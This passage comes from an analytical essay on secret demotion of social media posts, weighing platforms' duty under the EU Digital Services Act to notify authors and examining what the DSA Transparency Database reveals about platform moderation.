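Platforms also argue that notice is expensive, as X did in Amsterdam. An automated message costs very little, so most of the expense would come from dealing with the replies. Facebook demoted 167 million COVID-19 posts. If 1% of those posts had drawn a complaint and a moderator had spent two minutes on each, the work would have taken about 56,000 hours, or 33 people working for a year. If 10% had, it would have taken 330 people. Facebook could have afforded either, though a thorough review would take longer than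 two minutes.

The cost also depends on how much platforms have to explain. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court (2022) ruled against Florida's demand for detailed explanations but let the law's other disclosure rules stand because they were "far less burdensome". That judgment no longer holds, but the distinction is sensible. Brown adds that moderation staff can typically already see which penalties a platform has applied to a post, so the platform would not have to collect anything new to show them to the author.

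### Could secrecy be better for everyone?

Hojati and Nault, business researchers at the University of Calgary, use an economic model to ask whether secret restrictions could benefit users as a whole. They place each user on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how extreme that person's posts are. Users enjoy posting and reading, but may dislike reading posts that are too extreme for them. Users know whether the platform openly removes posts, but have only a belief about how likely it is to hide posts secretly. They then decide whether to join, and the platform chooses the policy that earns it the most.

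In the model, open removal makes a platform more pleasant for moderate users but drives away extreme ones. Secret hiding also spares readers the extreme posts, but the people who wrote them stay because they cannot be sure their posts were hidden. The platform gets more users and higher profits than it would from removal, and it hides more posts than it would have removed. If users think it moderately likely that the platform hides posts, total welfare, which includes profit, is higher than under removal or no moderation. This is the closest the literature comes to a proof that not telling users can be good for society.

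This result is fragile. Users themselves are never better off under secret hiding than under no moderation. If the people with the most extreme posts are also the most suspicious, which seems plausible, secret hiding leaves both users and society worse off than either open removal or no moderation. The gains depend on users remaining uncertain, so platforms have no motive to tell them, as Hojati and Nault observe. The model also leaves out the policy most relevant here, which is demoting a post and telling its author, so it cannot show that silence is better than notice.

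### Who decides who the bad actors are

The case for secrecy is persuasive for pill sellers and predators, but the platform decides who gets treated like them, and nobody else sees the decision. In 2020 the news site The Intercept reported on leaked documents in which TikTok told moderators to keep certain videos out of users' "For You" feeds. According to Nicholas, the grounds included "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles" and a background of "dilapidated housing". The people in these videos were not probing a classifier for weaknesses. TikTok says it has retired the standards, but outsiders learned of them only through the leak.

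It can also be hard to tell evasion from compliance. If X had told Mekić which words its software had reacted to, he could have linked to an article without them. X might have called that compliance or evasion, and Leerssen notes that the platform alone decides which it is. He suspects that platforms exaggerate the security argument because secrecy also protects them from embarrassment. Facebook, for example, secretly exempted high-profile accounts from its routine moderation in a programme called XCheck, to avoid mistakes that might cause a scandal.

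Defenders of secrecy can reply that these are reasons to restrict it and let someone check it, not to abolish it. Nicholas proposes that platforms shadowban only people who are trying to find and exploit weaknesses in moderation, publish the circumstances in which they do so, and give independent researchers data on which posts and users they have shadowbanned. He expects that publishing the circumstances would do little damage, because anyone sophisticated enough to need shadowbanning already knows that platforms do it. This is a good answer, but it would rule out most of the secret demotion that platforms do now. They could almost never secretly demote borderline posts, since most people who post a dubious health claim are not looking for weaknesses in moderation.

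### Telling authors less than everything

Leerssen criticises the DSA for treating notice, explanation and appeal as a package, and suggests separating them. Where an explanation would be too revealing, or an appeal too expensive, the platform could still send a bare notice, such as "We have reduced the reach of your post of 3 May."

Such a message would be frustrating but useful. The author could stop wondering whether the audience had lost interest, and could ask the platform about the demotion or report it to a regulator or a journalist. Authors could compare messages and notice that the platform had demoted several posts on the same subject. Bare notice also spares the platform from explaining a classifier's reasons, which often make little sense in words. Facebook's software once classified a picture of onions as "overtly sexual". That decision would be hard to explain, but a person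 selling onions would need little explanation to see that something had gone wrong.

However, a bare notice can be nearly as useful to an evader as one with an explanation. The pill seller only needed to know which 13 advertisements the platform had caught, and 13 bare notices would reveal that. Withholding the explanation helps hide a platform's methods, but evaders can still use trial and error. Separating notice from explanation therefore helps with cost and with awkward classifiers, but platforms would still need an exception to notice for persistent spammers.

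Leerssen considers what such exceptions might depend on. The DSA's exception depends only on the content of the post. An exception could instead depend on the author, as the Platform-to-Business Regulation's does for repeat offenders. It could also depend on the rule being enforced, since secrecy might be easier to justify for child abuse imagery or cyberstalking than for clickbait or conspiracy theories. An exception could also cover new accounts, which spammers open in large numbers. Under the DSA, an account with no followers or history has the same right to notice as what he calls an "established pillar of the community".

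An exception based on the rule a post is flagged under would work badly in the one case that courts have examined closely. X's software flagged Mekić's post under its policy against child abuse, so such an exception would have let X lawfully keep quiet about its mistake. Brown's 40-year-old is easier to identify by what he does repeatedly, whatever words he uses, which favours basing the exception on the author instead. But if a platform never tells people about their early violations, it may count them as repeat offenders because of errors they had no chance to correct. Some thresholds are also low. YouTube has escalated its penalties for copyright violations after as few as three in six months. An exception for repeat offenders would be much fairer if it began only after the platform had notified the author a few times.

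Secrecy could also have a time limit. To protect investigations, US law sometimes forbids companies to tell users that the government has demanded their data. CDT reports that some companies tell the user once the prohibition ends, and asks legislators to consider limiting how long such orders last. A platform could likewise stay silent for three months while it dismantled a network of fake accounts, and then notify everyone it had restricted. Real people restricted by mistake would still find out, though late.

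Authors might instead look up penalties for themselves. Brown suggests letting all users see the history of moderation applied to a given post or account. This would spare people a stream of messages about minor penalties and let them compare their treatment with other people's. An author could ask, for example, why the platform had flagged one post and not a very similar one by someone else. This approach would not satisfy Article 17, because authors would have to look for the information themselves. A public history could also hurt the people it was meant to help. Mekić would have been entitled to know that X's software had associated him with child abuse material, but he might not have wanted his 20,000 followers to know it. Letting authors see only their own histories would avoid that problem but would remove much of the scope for comparison.

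Platforms could also explain their rules without notifying anybody, as Facebook did when it published the list that Hirsch was defending. *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) describes the kinds of post whose reach Facebook reduces, and Facebook has since archived changes to the list. A news publisher could learn from it that Facebook penalises articles without a byline, and start adding bylines. This gives people what Macdonald and Vaughan call "fair warning" in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*. Publishing the rules does not help an author whose post Facebook has demoted by mistake, because someone who followed the rules has no reason to suspect a penalty.

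### Research for the public instead of notices for authors

On democratic grounds, Brown suggests that publishing research on demotion might serve the public better than notifying authors immediately. For example, journalists at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that Instagram heavily demoted non-graphic images of war. They did not find evidence that it treated pro-Palestinian users worse than pro-Israeli ones, though Meta's staff could settle the question much more easily with internal data.

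Suppose a platform demotes 400 out of 10,000 posts by one political group and 100 out of 10,000 by another. If it notifies all 500 authors, each learns about one post, and none learns that the platform demotes the first group's posts four times as often. Even the totals would not prove unfairness, because the first group might break the rules more, so someone would have to recheck the decisions. If 200 of the 400 demotions turned out to be mistakes, but only 10 of the 100, then the platform wrongly demotes the first group's posts 20 times as often. Individual notices would reveal this only if somebody collected them and reviewed the posts.

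The value of this research depends on who conducts it. Brown thinks it naive to expect platforms to investigate whether they treat minorities unfairly, especially when their leaders are cooperating with Donald Trump's campaign against diversity programmes. If they study only bias against conservatives, the public will get an incomplete account. Brown therefore concludes that visible histories might work better, although earlier in the essay published research seemed enough. Nicholas's proposal to give outside researchers the data avoids this problem, provided that platforms do not choose the researchers or the questions. Large-scale access has a precedent in the work of the researchers writing for Tech Policy Press, who analysed all the content that spread on Facebook during the 2020 US election to see how it travelled as the company's moderation measures changed.

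Even good published research does little for individual authors. If a platform reported that 3% of its demotions were mistakes, the public could judge its classifiers, but people whose posts were wrongly demoted would still not know that this had happened to them.

A harder problem for every form of partial disclosure is that silence becomes ambiguous. If a platform notifies every author whose post it demotes, authors who hear nothing can assume that their posts have not been demoted. Once there are exceptions, an author who hears nothing may have had a post demoted without notice, and suspicious people will believe that this has happened to them.

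Notifying demoted authors, with narrow exceptions, still removes most of the doubt. Suppose 100 authors' views have dropped and the platform has demoted 10 of them. If it notifies nobody, each author has a 10% chance of having been demoted. If it notifies eight and keeps two secret, each of the remaining 92 has a chance of about 2%. This improvement depends on the exceptions staying narrow and the platform keeping to them. Authors cannot verify that, so regulators or researchers would need to examine the secret cases.

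Leerssen wants more flexible exceptions than the DSA's, but thinks the law was right to make openness the default. Platforms' claims about the need for secrecy have mostly gone untested. Under a general duty of notice, platforms have to argue for each exception in public, and legislators can refuse it, whereas if secrecy is the default, everyone else has to argue against penalties they cannot see.

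The strength of each position depends on the answers to five questions. Platforms can give notice only if they can distinguish a demotion from ordinary ranking, which some people think is impossible. The value of a new duty depends on how much platforms already disclose. Due process matters more if authors would use a notice to correct mistakes than if it would only anger or discourage them, so we need to know how they react to silence and to notice. Brown's argument about the public is stronger if hidden demotion also misleads audiences about what other people think. The case for secrecy depends on whether notice helps bad actors evade moderation.

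## Whether a demotion can be told apart from ordinary ranking

A platform can tell people that their posts have been demoted only if it can identify which posts it has demoted. Other penalties are easy to identify, since a post is either online or deleted, and a video either earns advertising money or does not. But a platform ranks every post, and one post can rise only if others fall. Critics of the idea of demotion therefore object that there is no neutral position for a post to be demoted from.

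Gillespie argues that a post has no normal reach with which to compare its reduced reach, and he concludes, in a passage that Leerssen quotes, that "it is nearly impossible to be transparent about reduction policies". He also points out that demotion works by the same means as recommendation. The software already weighs signals in a post's favour, such as how recent it is or whether the viewer's friends liked it, and demotion adds a signal against it.

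In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Daphne Keller, a lawyer who worked at Google until 2015, starts from the opposite complaint, that platforms give harmful posts too much reach. She asks what a service that amplified nothing would look like. Even in the obvious candidate, a feed with the newest posts at the top, an account that posts every few seconds would crowd out the others. If 50 people you follow repost the same thing, the platform must either show it 50 times or depart from strict order. Platform rules also affect what people post, since a ban on full nudity encourages them to post partial nudity.

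Keller's argument is strongest against laws that would limit amplification, because they need a standard for how much reach is too much. A duty of notice needs only a way to identify penalties, but this means separating penalties on particular posts from changes to a whole ranking system, which her essay deliberately groups together.

Google raised the same difficulty when it lobbied over the draft DSA. In its paper *User notification and redress* (2022), it warned that a duty covering "visibility" might extend to ordinary ranking and bombard users with notifications every day. Google asked legislators to remove the references to visibility, ranking and demotions. They kept demotion in the law, so platforms and courts now have to work out how to distinguish it from ordinary ranking.

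### Using the platform's own score as the baseline

Leerssen proposes using the platform's own prediction of relevance as the baseline. One part of the software scores posts by how likely a viewer is to engage with them. Other parts then adjust those scores for other reasons, such as a classifier marking a post as clickbait. Leerssen counts these later reductions as demotions, so identifying one doesn't require deciding how much reach the post deserved.

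He applies this to Facebook's account of its News Feed. After Facebook's software gathers and scores candidate posts, it checks them against rules on things like spam and borderline content, a step Facebook calls "integrity processes". If the software lowers a post's score at this step, it has demoted the post.

But taken literally, the definition covers too much. Facebook also has a "contextual pass" that adjusts the feed for variety, so if a cookery page posts six recipes in a morning, some of them may drop. X's published code similarly lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. It also penalises posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, according to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. If such adjustments counted as demotions, X would owe a notice for almost every post it considered showing to someone who didn't follow the author, producing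 the flood of notices that Google predicted.

Article 17 of the DSA solves most of this problem because it applies only when a platform considers a post illegal or contrary to its terms. A workable test is therefore whether the software lowered the post's standing after estimating its relevance, and did so because a person or classifier had marked the post under a rule. Leerssen seems to have this in mind, since he treats Facebook's demotions as part of its integrity processes.

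Bonuses complicate the test because only relative scores affect the order of a feed. Raising the scores of 95 posts out of 100 by 25% produces the same order as cutting the other five by 20%. In 2023 Twitter's code could double a paying subscriber's score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among followers, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Authors who did not pay ranked lower as a result, but nobody had cut their scores or accused them of breaking a rule, so Article 17 would not entitle them to a notice. However, a platform could disguise a penalty by giving a bonus to every post that its classifier had not marked, and a court should treat that as a demotion of the marked posts.

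### Four test cases

A spam penalty, in which software lowers a post's score because a classifier marked it as spam, is a demotion on any sensible definition. The DSA requires the platform to notify the author unless the post falls within its exception for deceptive commercial spam.

A demotion can still be told apart from ordinary ranking when the platform applies it everywhere at once. *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (DSA Observatory, 2026) reports that Facebook introduced 63 temporary emergency measures before the 2020 US election, including "proportional demotion" of posts likely to contain hate speech or incitement, and lower ranking for posts that matched keywords about voter fraud. These measures covered the whole platform, but the software still picked out particular posts, so if Facebook did the same in the EU today, it would have to notify the people who posted them.

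Some platforms instead mark a post "not eligible for recommendation", and their software leaves it out of the pool of posts it might show to people who do not follow the author. The software may never compute a score for those viewers, so there is nothing to reduce. But this is delisting, which needs no baseline because a post is either eligible or not. The Amsterdam court held that Article 17 covered similar restrictions on Mekić's account. The platform would owe a notice if the flag enforced a rule, but not if its software left out a post for being too old or containing a word the viewer has muted, as X's software does.

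Flags on accounts are harder to classify. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, writes that a video's visibility on YouTube depends on clicks and viewing time, but also on any copyright claims or strikes against the uploader. A strike could therefore reduce the reach of later videos that break no rule. YouTube could notify the uploader once, when it imposes the strike, as long as the message explains the effect on later videos. Meta failed to explain such consequences to Vandendriessche.

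Facebook added "angry" and several other reactions in 2016. To encourage people to use them, it at first counted each as a stronger sign of engagement than a like. According to *Washington Post* reporting that Leerssen cites, the company later found that angry reactions were associated with low-quality posts and disinformation, and cut their weight to zero.

In an invented example, the software estimates that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and an 8% chance of reacting angrily. A like counts for 1 and an angry reaction for 5, so the post scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. If the platform stops counting angry reactions, the score falls to 0.10, the same as if a classifier had flagged the post and the platform had cut its score to a fifth.

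Yet the author would get no notice, because Facebook changed how it calculated relevance for every post and did not single this one out. A report about police violence might lose as much reach as a hoax, without Facebook having judged either. If Facebook had notified everyone whose posts drew angry reactions, it would have sent the same announcement to millions of people. A public announcement makes more sense, and Article 27 of the DSA already requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Leerssen suggests adding a log of changes, so that an author whose views suddenly fell could check whether the formula had changed that week.

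Some critics would still call a change to the ranking formula moderation. Gillespie applies the word to a decision to show everyone less political content, and Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions partly to slow disinformation. Leerssen thinks targeted cuts deserve separate safeguards because they let a platform single out a particular opinion, whereas a change of formula is less precise. That is a good reason to treat them differently, though a change of formula can still hurt some groups much more than others. If angry reactions counted for less, campaigners whose supporters respond to bad news with them would lose more reach than people who post holiday photographs.

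The last case is a model trained from the start to predict low value for a type of post. Suppose a platform wants to show fewer videos that promote miracle cures. It pays people to rate videos, instructs them to rate miracle cures as worthless, and trains its ranking model on the ratings as well as on viewers' clicks. A new miracle-cure video gets a low score immediately. No later step reduces the score, so the video falls outside Leerssen's definition, even though the policy is as targeted as a spam penalty and may reduce the author's audience just as much.

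A model might also give posts about miracle cures low scores because viewers scroll past them. That would be ordinary ranking, but the scores could be identical, and the difference is in the training data, which people who post cannot see. Friedmann's definition of shadowbanning depends on whether the platform reduces visibility intentionally, so it would cover the policy but not the viewers' indifference. It would also seem to cover the change to angry reactions, and perhaps most other changes to a ranking formula, since engineers normally make them so that some posts will rise and others fall.

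The DSA also defines content moderation partly by purpose, as activities "aimed, in particular, at" dealing with illegal content or content that breaks a platform's terms. A platform that trained its model to demote posts promoting miracle cures because they broke its terms would arguably be moderating. But Husovec explains that this definition mostly determines what platforms must report publicly. Authors have procedural rights only against the decisions listed in Article 17. A platform might therefore have to disclose the policy in general terms but not notify individual authors.

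Leerssen thinks Article 17 might encourage platforms to move their most controversial measures into parts of the system that the law does not recognise as moderation, just as laws that require public meetings can push legislators into private conversations.

### Whether, and by how much

A platform's own software applies any separate penalty that demotes a post, so the platform can know that it demoted the post and how large the penalty was (a multiplier of 0.2, for example). But it cannot know how many views the author lost. Gillespie's objection is about those lost views, so it does not show that platforms are unable to give notice.

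Platforms can estimate the average loss of views from demotion. In a Facebook experiment that Keller cites, demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false reduced their views by 80% on average. At that rate, a demoted post with 500 views would have had 2,500 without the penalty. But an individual post may have lost anywhere from almost none of its views, if nobody wanted to share it, to nearly all of them, if it was about to spread widely.

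Leerssen suggests comparing demoted and undemoted posts from the same account, though he says this would give only rough estimates. A platform could do better by randomly exempting one in every hundred posts marked for demotion and comparing the views of exempted and demoted posts. This would measure the average effect of demotion, but not the effect on one author, and the platform would have to let some posts it considered harmful reach their full audience. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* finds that defining the posts of interest and choosing a baseline for such measures is relatively easy, and that separating the algorithm's effect from people's behaviour is harder.

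Even good data can support conflicting answers. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* describes a study of Twitter that found no association between individual politicians' amplification and their party, although amplification could differ between parties when the researchers treated each party as a group. A court deciding whether a platform favoured one party would first have to choose between these measures.

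An estimate of the loss is necessary for claiming damages or judging whether a penalty was proportionate, but not for finding out whether the platform demoted a post. If Meta had been required to disclose the penalty itself, Vandendriessche would not have needed to argue from his viewing figures that it had continued.

### A minimum threshold

Some penalties may be too small to be worth a message. Leerssen considers the argument that a 1% demotion raises no due process concerns and should be exempt. Husovec agrees "to a limited extent" that rights should grow with the severity of a measure, so that closing an account requires a fuller procedure than labelling a post as sensitive. Article 17 sets no minimum threshold for demotions, but legislators could add one.

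A threshold based on lost views would be unworkable, because platforms cannot know how many views a post lost. Leerssen opposes numerical thresholds for this reason. A threshold based on the multiplier would at least use a number the platform has. Legislators could, for example, require notice for any multiplier below 0.9.

But a small cut can matter more than a large one. In the earlier example, the viewer stopped scrolling at a score of 0.45. A post that scored 0.80 stayed in view after a 30% cut, but a 5% cut to a post that scored 0.46 would lower it to 0.437 and out of view. With the threshold, only the first post's author would get a notice, even though the viewer still saw that post.

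Platforms could also divide a large penalty into small ones. Ten successive cuts of 5% reduce a score by about 40%. The law would have to count the combined effect of every penalty on a post, and probably on the account as well. Even then, an author who posts every day might lose a few viewers each time and never hear about it. It would be simpler to require notice of every rule-based penalty and let platforms put the minor ones in a monthly summary. However, Article 17 currently requires notice by the time the restriction begins.

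### When one model does most of the work

Leerssen's test is easiest to apply when separate programs score posts and enforce rules, but platforms are now giving more of the work to single large models. Social Media Today reports that Elon Musk described X's feed as purely AI-driven since November 2025. According to X's documentation, updated in May 2026, the company has removed every "hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics, or rules of thumb. A model based on Grok uses each viewer's past activity to predict 15 things the viewer might do with a post.

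X's software predicts how likely a viewer is to block or mute the author or report the post, and lowers the post's relevance score accordingly. People often report a post because they think it breaks the rules, so the model may push down rule-breaking posts before any classifier has marked them. It may also push down a lawful opinion that many similar viewers report. Under Leerssen's definition this is ordinary ranking, because the software is predicting how the viewer will react, so the author would get no notice.

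X still keeps some moderation separate from ranking. Its published code has a filter that removes posts marked as spam, violence or gore after the software has ranked the candidates. A separate service, Grox, has classifiers that detect spam and help enforce policies. At these points X could record that it had restricted a post and notify the author. The model also scores each post for a given viewer independently of the other candidates, so if X later cut that score, it could compare the numbers before and after.

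The code does not show whether X always keeps the two kinds of judgement apart. DEV Community found that the release includes judgements about posts in the information passed around the feed, but does not show how the live system uses all of them. X published a small trained model with the code, so outsiders can run the process, but they cannot inspect the model that ranks real feeds. If X used Grox's judgements to train the real model, a post could lose reach for breaking a rule without the filter acting on it.

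Platforms have practical reasons to keep rule enforcement separate from ranking. They can change a classifier's threshold in an afternoon, which is faster than retraining a large model. They can also lift a penalty from one post after a successful appeal, which is much harder if the penalty is spread through a model's training. But platforms may still merge enforcement into ranking if doing so lets them avoid sending notices.

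A platform that trains a model on policy judgements could still notify some authors. If it used a classifier to label the training examples, it could run the same classifier on new posts and tell people when it marked theirs. The message would have to say that the post belonged to a type the system was trained to rank low, since the platform could not prove that this had determined the post's position. That would still give the author something to dispute. Notifying people this way would also require the platform to admit what it had trained the model to do, and regulators would have to check the training data themselves. Leerssen already advises regulators not to take platforms' descriptions of their ranking systems at face value.

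## What platforms disclose now

Online platforms that demote a post in the EU must give its author a statement of reasons. Article 24(5) of the DSA also requires them to send a copy of every statement of reasons to the European Commission, which has published the copies in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023. Platforms also publish transparency reports with total figures, and some let authors check the status of their posts in the app. These sources reveal much more about removal than about demotion.

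### How a decision becomes a public record

Before submitting records to the database, a platform registers with its national regulator and practises on a test version, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*. It can then fill in a web form for each decision or have its software submit up to 100 at a time. The database rejects any record that lacks a required field, along with the rest of its batch. Platforms must leave out personal data, and the form has no field for the post itself. Platforms send the post's author a copy separately, and the public record doesn't show whether it arrived.

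The current version of the form, which dates from July 2025, has no option for delisting, the restriction X placed on Mekić's account. The options for visibility are removal, disabling access, demotion, an age limit, a limit on interaction, a label and "other". If X recorded the restriction on this version, it would have to call it a demotion or choose "other" and describe it in up to 500 characters. The options for accounts are suspension and termination, and neither fits an account that stays open but does not come up in searches.

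X would then state whether it acted because the post was illegal or because it broke the platform's terms. For a breach of terms, X would have to cite the clause and explain in up to 2,000 characters why the post broke it. A separate field holds up to 5,000 characters on the facts behind the decision. X would also choose a category from a fixed list that runs from animal welfare to violence. It would probably pick "protection of minors" and could add the keyword "child sexual abuse material".

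On the form, X would also state whether it acted on its own initiative or on a report, whether software detected the post, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. It would enter the date of the post, 11 October 2023, the date the restriction began and, unless the restriction was indefinite, its end date. It would also list the countries where the restriction applied.

Anyone reading this record would learn that X's software had restricted a text post under its child safety rules. The post's link to a newspaper article shows that the decision was a mistake, but readers would learn about the link only if X mentioned it in a free-text field.

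The public can search records for 180 days, after which they are available only in downloadable files, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* also describes a dashboard that covers five years and needs little technical skill.

### How much each platform reports

In early September 2026 the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By 16 November the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), an analysis of what records of decisions should contain.

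The home page ranks disabling access, removal and "other" as the three most common restrictions. Demotion therefore came fourth at best, so it made up at most a quarter of the restrictions recorded and probably far less.

Most of these records have nothing to do with social media. Google Shopping alone submitted 67.8% of them in the database's first 100 days, so any average across the whole database mainly describes shopping. Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that nearly all of Google Shopping's records concern product listings that the marketplace does not accept.

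*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), the first detailed study of social media in the database, avoided this problem by leaving the shops out. It analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024.

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Share that were visibility restrictions | Most common visibility restriction |
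|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.77 | 98.3% | Removal |
| Facebook | 79.05 | 42.9% | Removal |
| Pinterest | 60.30 | 99.95% | Other |
| YouTube | 19.27 | 98.0% | Removal |
| Instagram | 8.11 | 44.1% | Removal |
| Snapchat | 1.12 | 80.2% | Disabling access |
| X | 0.47 | 71.4% | Other |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 | 99.8% | Removal |

About 85% of these statements recorded visibility restrictions, but the database counts removal as a visibility restriction, so the figure doesn't show how common demotion was. Demotion was not the most common visibility restriction on any of the eight platforms, so it made up less than half of the visibility restrictions on each, and no more than about 21% of all records on Facebook. Pinterest and X mostly chose "other", which could include demotions and delistings that they described in their own words.

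Facebook and Instagram have low shares because more than half of their records concerned suspended or terminated accounts. The volume of statements varies much more than the shares do. TikTok filed 1.36 statements for each logged-in monthly user, about 170 times X's 0.008. Automation explains some of this gap, since TikTok marked 92% of its decisions as fully automated and software can act on far more posts than people can.

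Platforms also differ in what they record. X claimed that it had used no automation, that it had acted on each post it moderated on the day the post appeared, and that 99.8% of these posts were "synthetic media", a category meant for material such as AI-generated images. Human moderators could hardly have worked that fast, and the third claim is also hard to believe. Facebook and Instagram marked no decision as fully automated either, although Meta stated in its own reports for that year that 94% of removals on Facebook and 98% on Instagram were made automatically.

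### Records and reports that do not match

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year and other services to do so at least once a year. Companies used to format these reports differently, but the European Commission made a common template compulsory from July 2025, and the first reports to use it were due in late February 2026, according to its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Snap's report for Snapchat, *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), consists of eleven standard files on matters such as users' reports, appeals, automation and staff.

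Because the reports now share a format, researchers can check them against the database by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for the same eight platforms, using all 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025. They compared the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own terms, which should be about the same in the reports and the database.

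| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube (other content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The reports contain about 794 million actions, and the database contains about 625 million. YouTube's figures for advertisements are almost the same in both, so Google is evidently able to file records. For everything else on YouTube, the report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database.

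Trujillo and colleagues caution that the data cannot show why the figures differ or which are right. Platforms may count differently or use different cutoff dates. The DSA's spam exception might also explain some of the gap, because a platform could still count exempt spam in its report. It is unlikely to explain all of the gap for X, since all of X's nearly 21 million actions would have to be spam. Mekić's post was not spam, and X restricted it on its own initiative under its own terms. X submitted no records of that kind in the second half of 2025.

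The new reports also include estimates of how often moderation software is right. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, but most posts break no rule, so software that flagged almost nothing would score nearly as high. Precision, the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, is more useful to authors, and Facebook estimated its software's precision at 96%. If that held for all 171.81 million actions in its report, Facebook would have made nearly seven million mistakes in six months.

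Precision is probably lower for demotion, since Facebook seems to demote the posts that its classifiers are less sure about.

Records can also arrive late. The median delay between a decision and its record was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. X submitted nothing on 52 of the 184 days. These delays apply to the public copies, and authors may have received theirs on time. But an author or journalist checking whether a sudden fall in views coincided with a wave of restrictions on X might have had to wait a month for the records.

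### What the statements contain

Platforms rarely cite the law in these statements. From a sample of 131 million statements from social media, shops, app stores and other services, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) estimated that over 99.8% give a breach of the platform's own terms as the ground. The European Commission reports 99% for the first half of 2025. Platforms have a reason to prefer their own terms, which are the same everywhere, while national laws vary. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area.

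In practice, the duty to give reasons requires platforms to explain their own rules. An author who wants to contest a decision can rarely look up a statute and has to rely on the platform to say which clause it applied and how.

Ground and category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms as the ground and "scams" as the category. The 99.8% figure therefore does not show that nearly all statements use a catch-all category for breaches of the platform's terms, although Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) read it that way in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) found that the average share of statements in the main catch-all category across the eight largest social media platforms was 42.68% in the first 100 days and 41.04% in a similar period a year later.

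Ranucci and colleagues make a better criticism of the form itself. Its catch-all category has its own keywords for nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. Every post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a platform can often choose between two accurate categories, one less informative than the other.

The free-text fields could make up for this, and Brandes tested whether they do. He drew one statement from each of 25 platforms in a computer-shuffled order, most of them from 2 November 2026. A language model graded each statement on ten questions, including who decided, on what facts and under which rule, and Brandes checked the grades. All 25 made clear who had decided and what the restriction was, but 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading.

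The best statement concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use, so its developer would know exactly what to fix. At the other extreme, one platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The database accepts this because it checks only that the field is not blank. Another platform admitted that it did not know when the content had appeared and that it had entered the date of its own decision so that the record would upload.

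None of the 25 statements included instructions for appealing. The public form has no field for them, and Article 17 requires them in the author's copy, so their absence here is not evidence that authors didn't receive them. The sample is small and includes marketplaces and a news site as well as social media. But both copies are supposed to explain why a post broke a rule, and a platform that gives the public no useful explanation may not have given the author a better one.

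### Whether the database registers a change in moderation

Large shifts do show up in the daily figures. Instagram submitted about 81,000 statements a day in the first 100 days, 1.2 million a day between March and October 2024, and 289,000 a day in the second half of 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies. That is close to the 76% fall in daily statements. The earlier fifteenfold rise is harder to interpret, and may reflect a change in what Instagram recorded rather than in what it restricted.

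Elections are a harder test because platforms say they take special measures for them. Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms between 1 March and 31 October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June. They compared trends before and after the vote in how many statements each platform submitted per day and how long it took to act on posts. They also looked for sudden changes and checked whether platforms acted after the vote on posts from the campaign.

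Researchers found no meaningful change in moderation around the elections. They could connect only one of the eight sharpest peaks with the vote. That peak came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments that had been up for weeks. They could make the connection because LinkedIn had categorised the comments as harm to civic discourse or elections. TikTok's peak in May involved mass account suspensions, but its explanations were too general to show whether these were related to the election.

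The result is hard to reconcile with the platforms' risk reports, in which several described extra measures for the election. If a platform demoted likely hate speech before the vote, as Facebook did before the 2020 US election, and recorded every demotion, the number of statements should have risen, unless the measure affected few posts. The platforms may have done less than they claimed, taken steps that produce no statement, such as hiring more staff, or demoted posts without recording it. The database doesn't show which of these happened.

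### What the database leaves out

The database omits both the post and the user, for good privacy reasons, so nobody can use it to check whether a decision was right. It also cannot show whether a platform treats one political group more harshly than another, because statements about left-wing and right-wing posts look the same. The database therefore cannot be used to answer Brown's question about whether the public can tell if moderation is fair, however many statements it contains.

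The database omits silent demotions because a platform that demotes a post without telling the author sends no statement of reasons, and so has no copy to submit. A low number of recorded demotions might mean that a platform seldom demotes posts or that it seldom discloses doing so. Comparing the database with the transparency reports, as Trujillo and colleagues did, reveals actions that a platform included in one but not the other, though not actions it left out of both.

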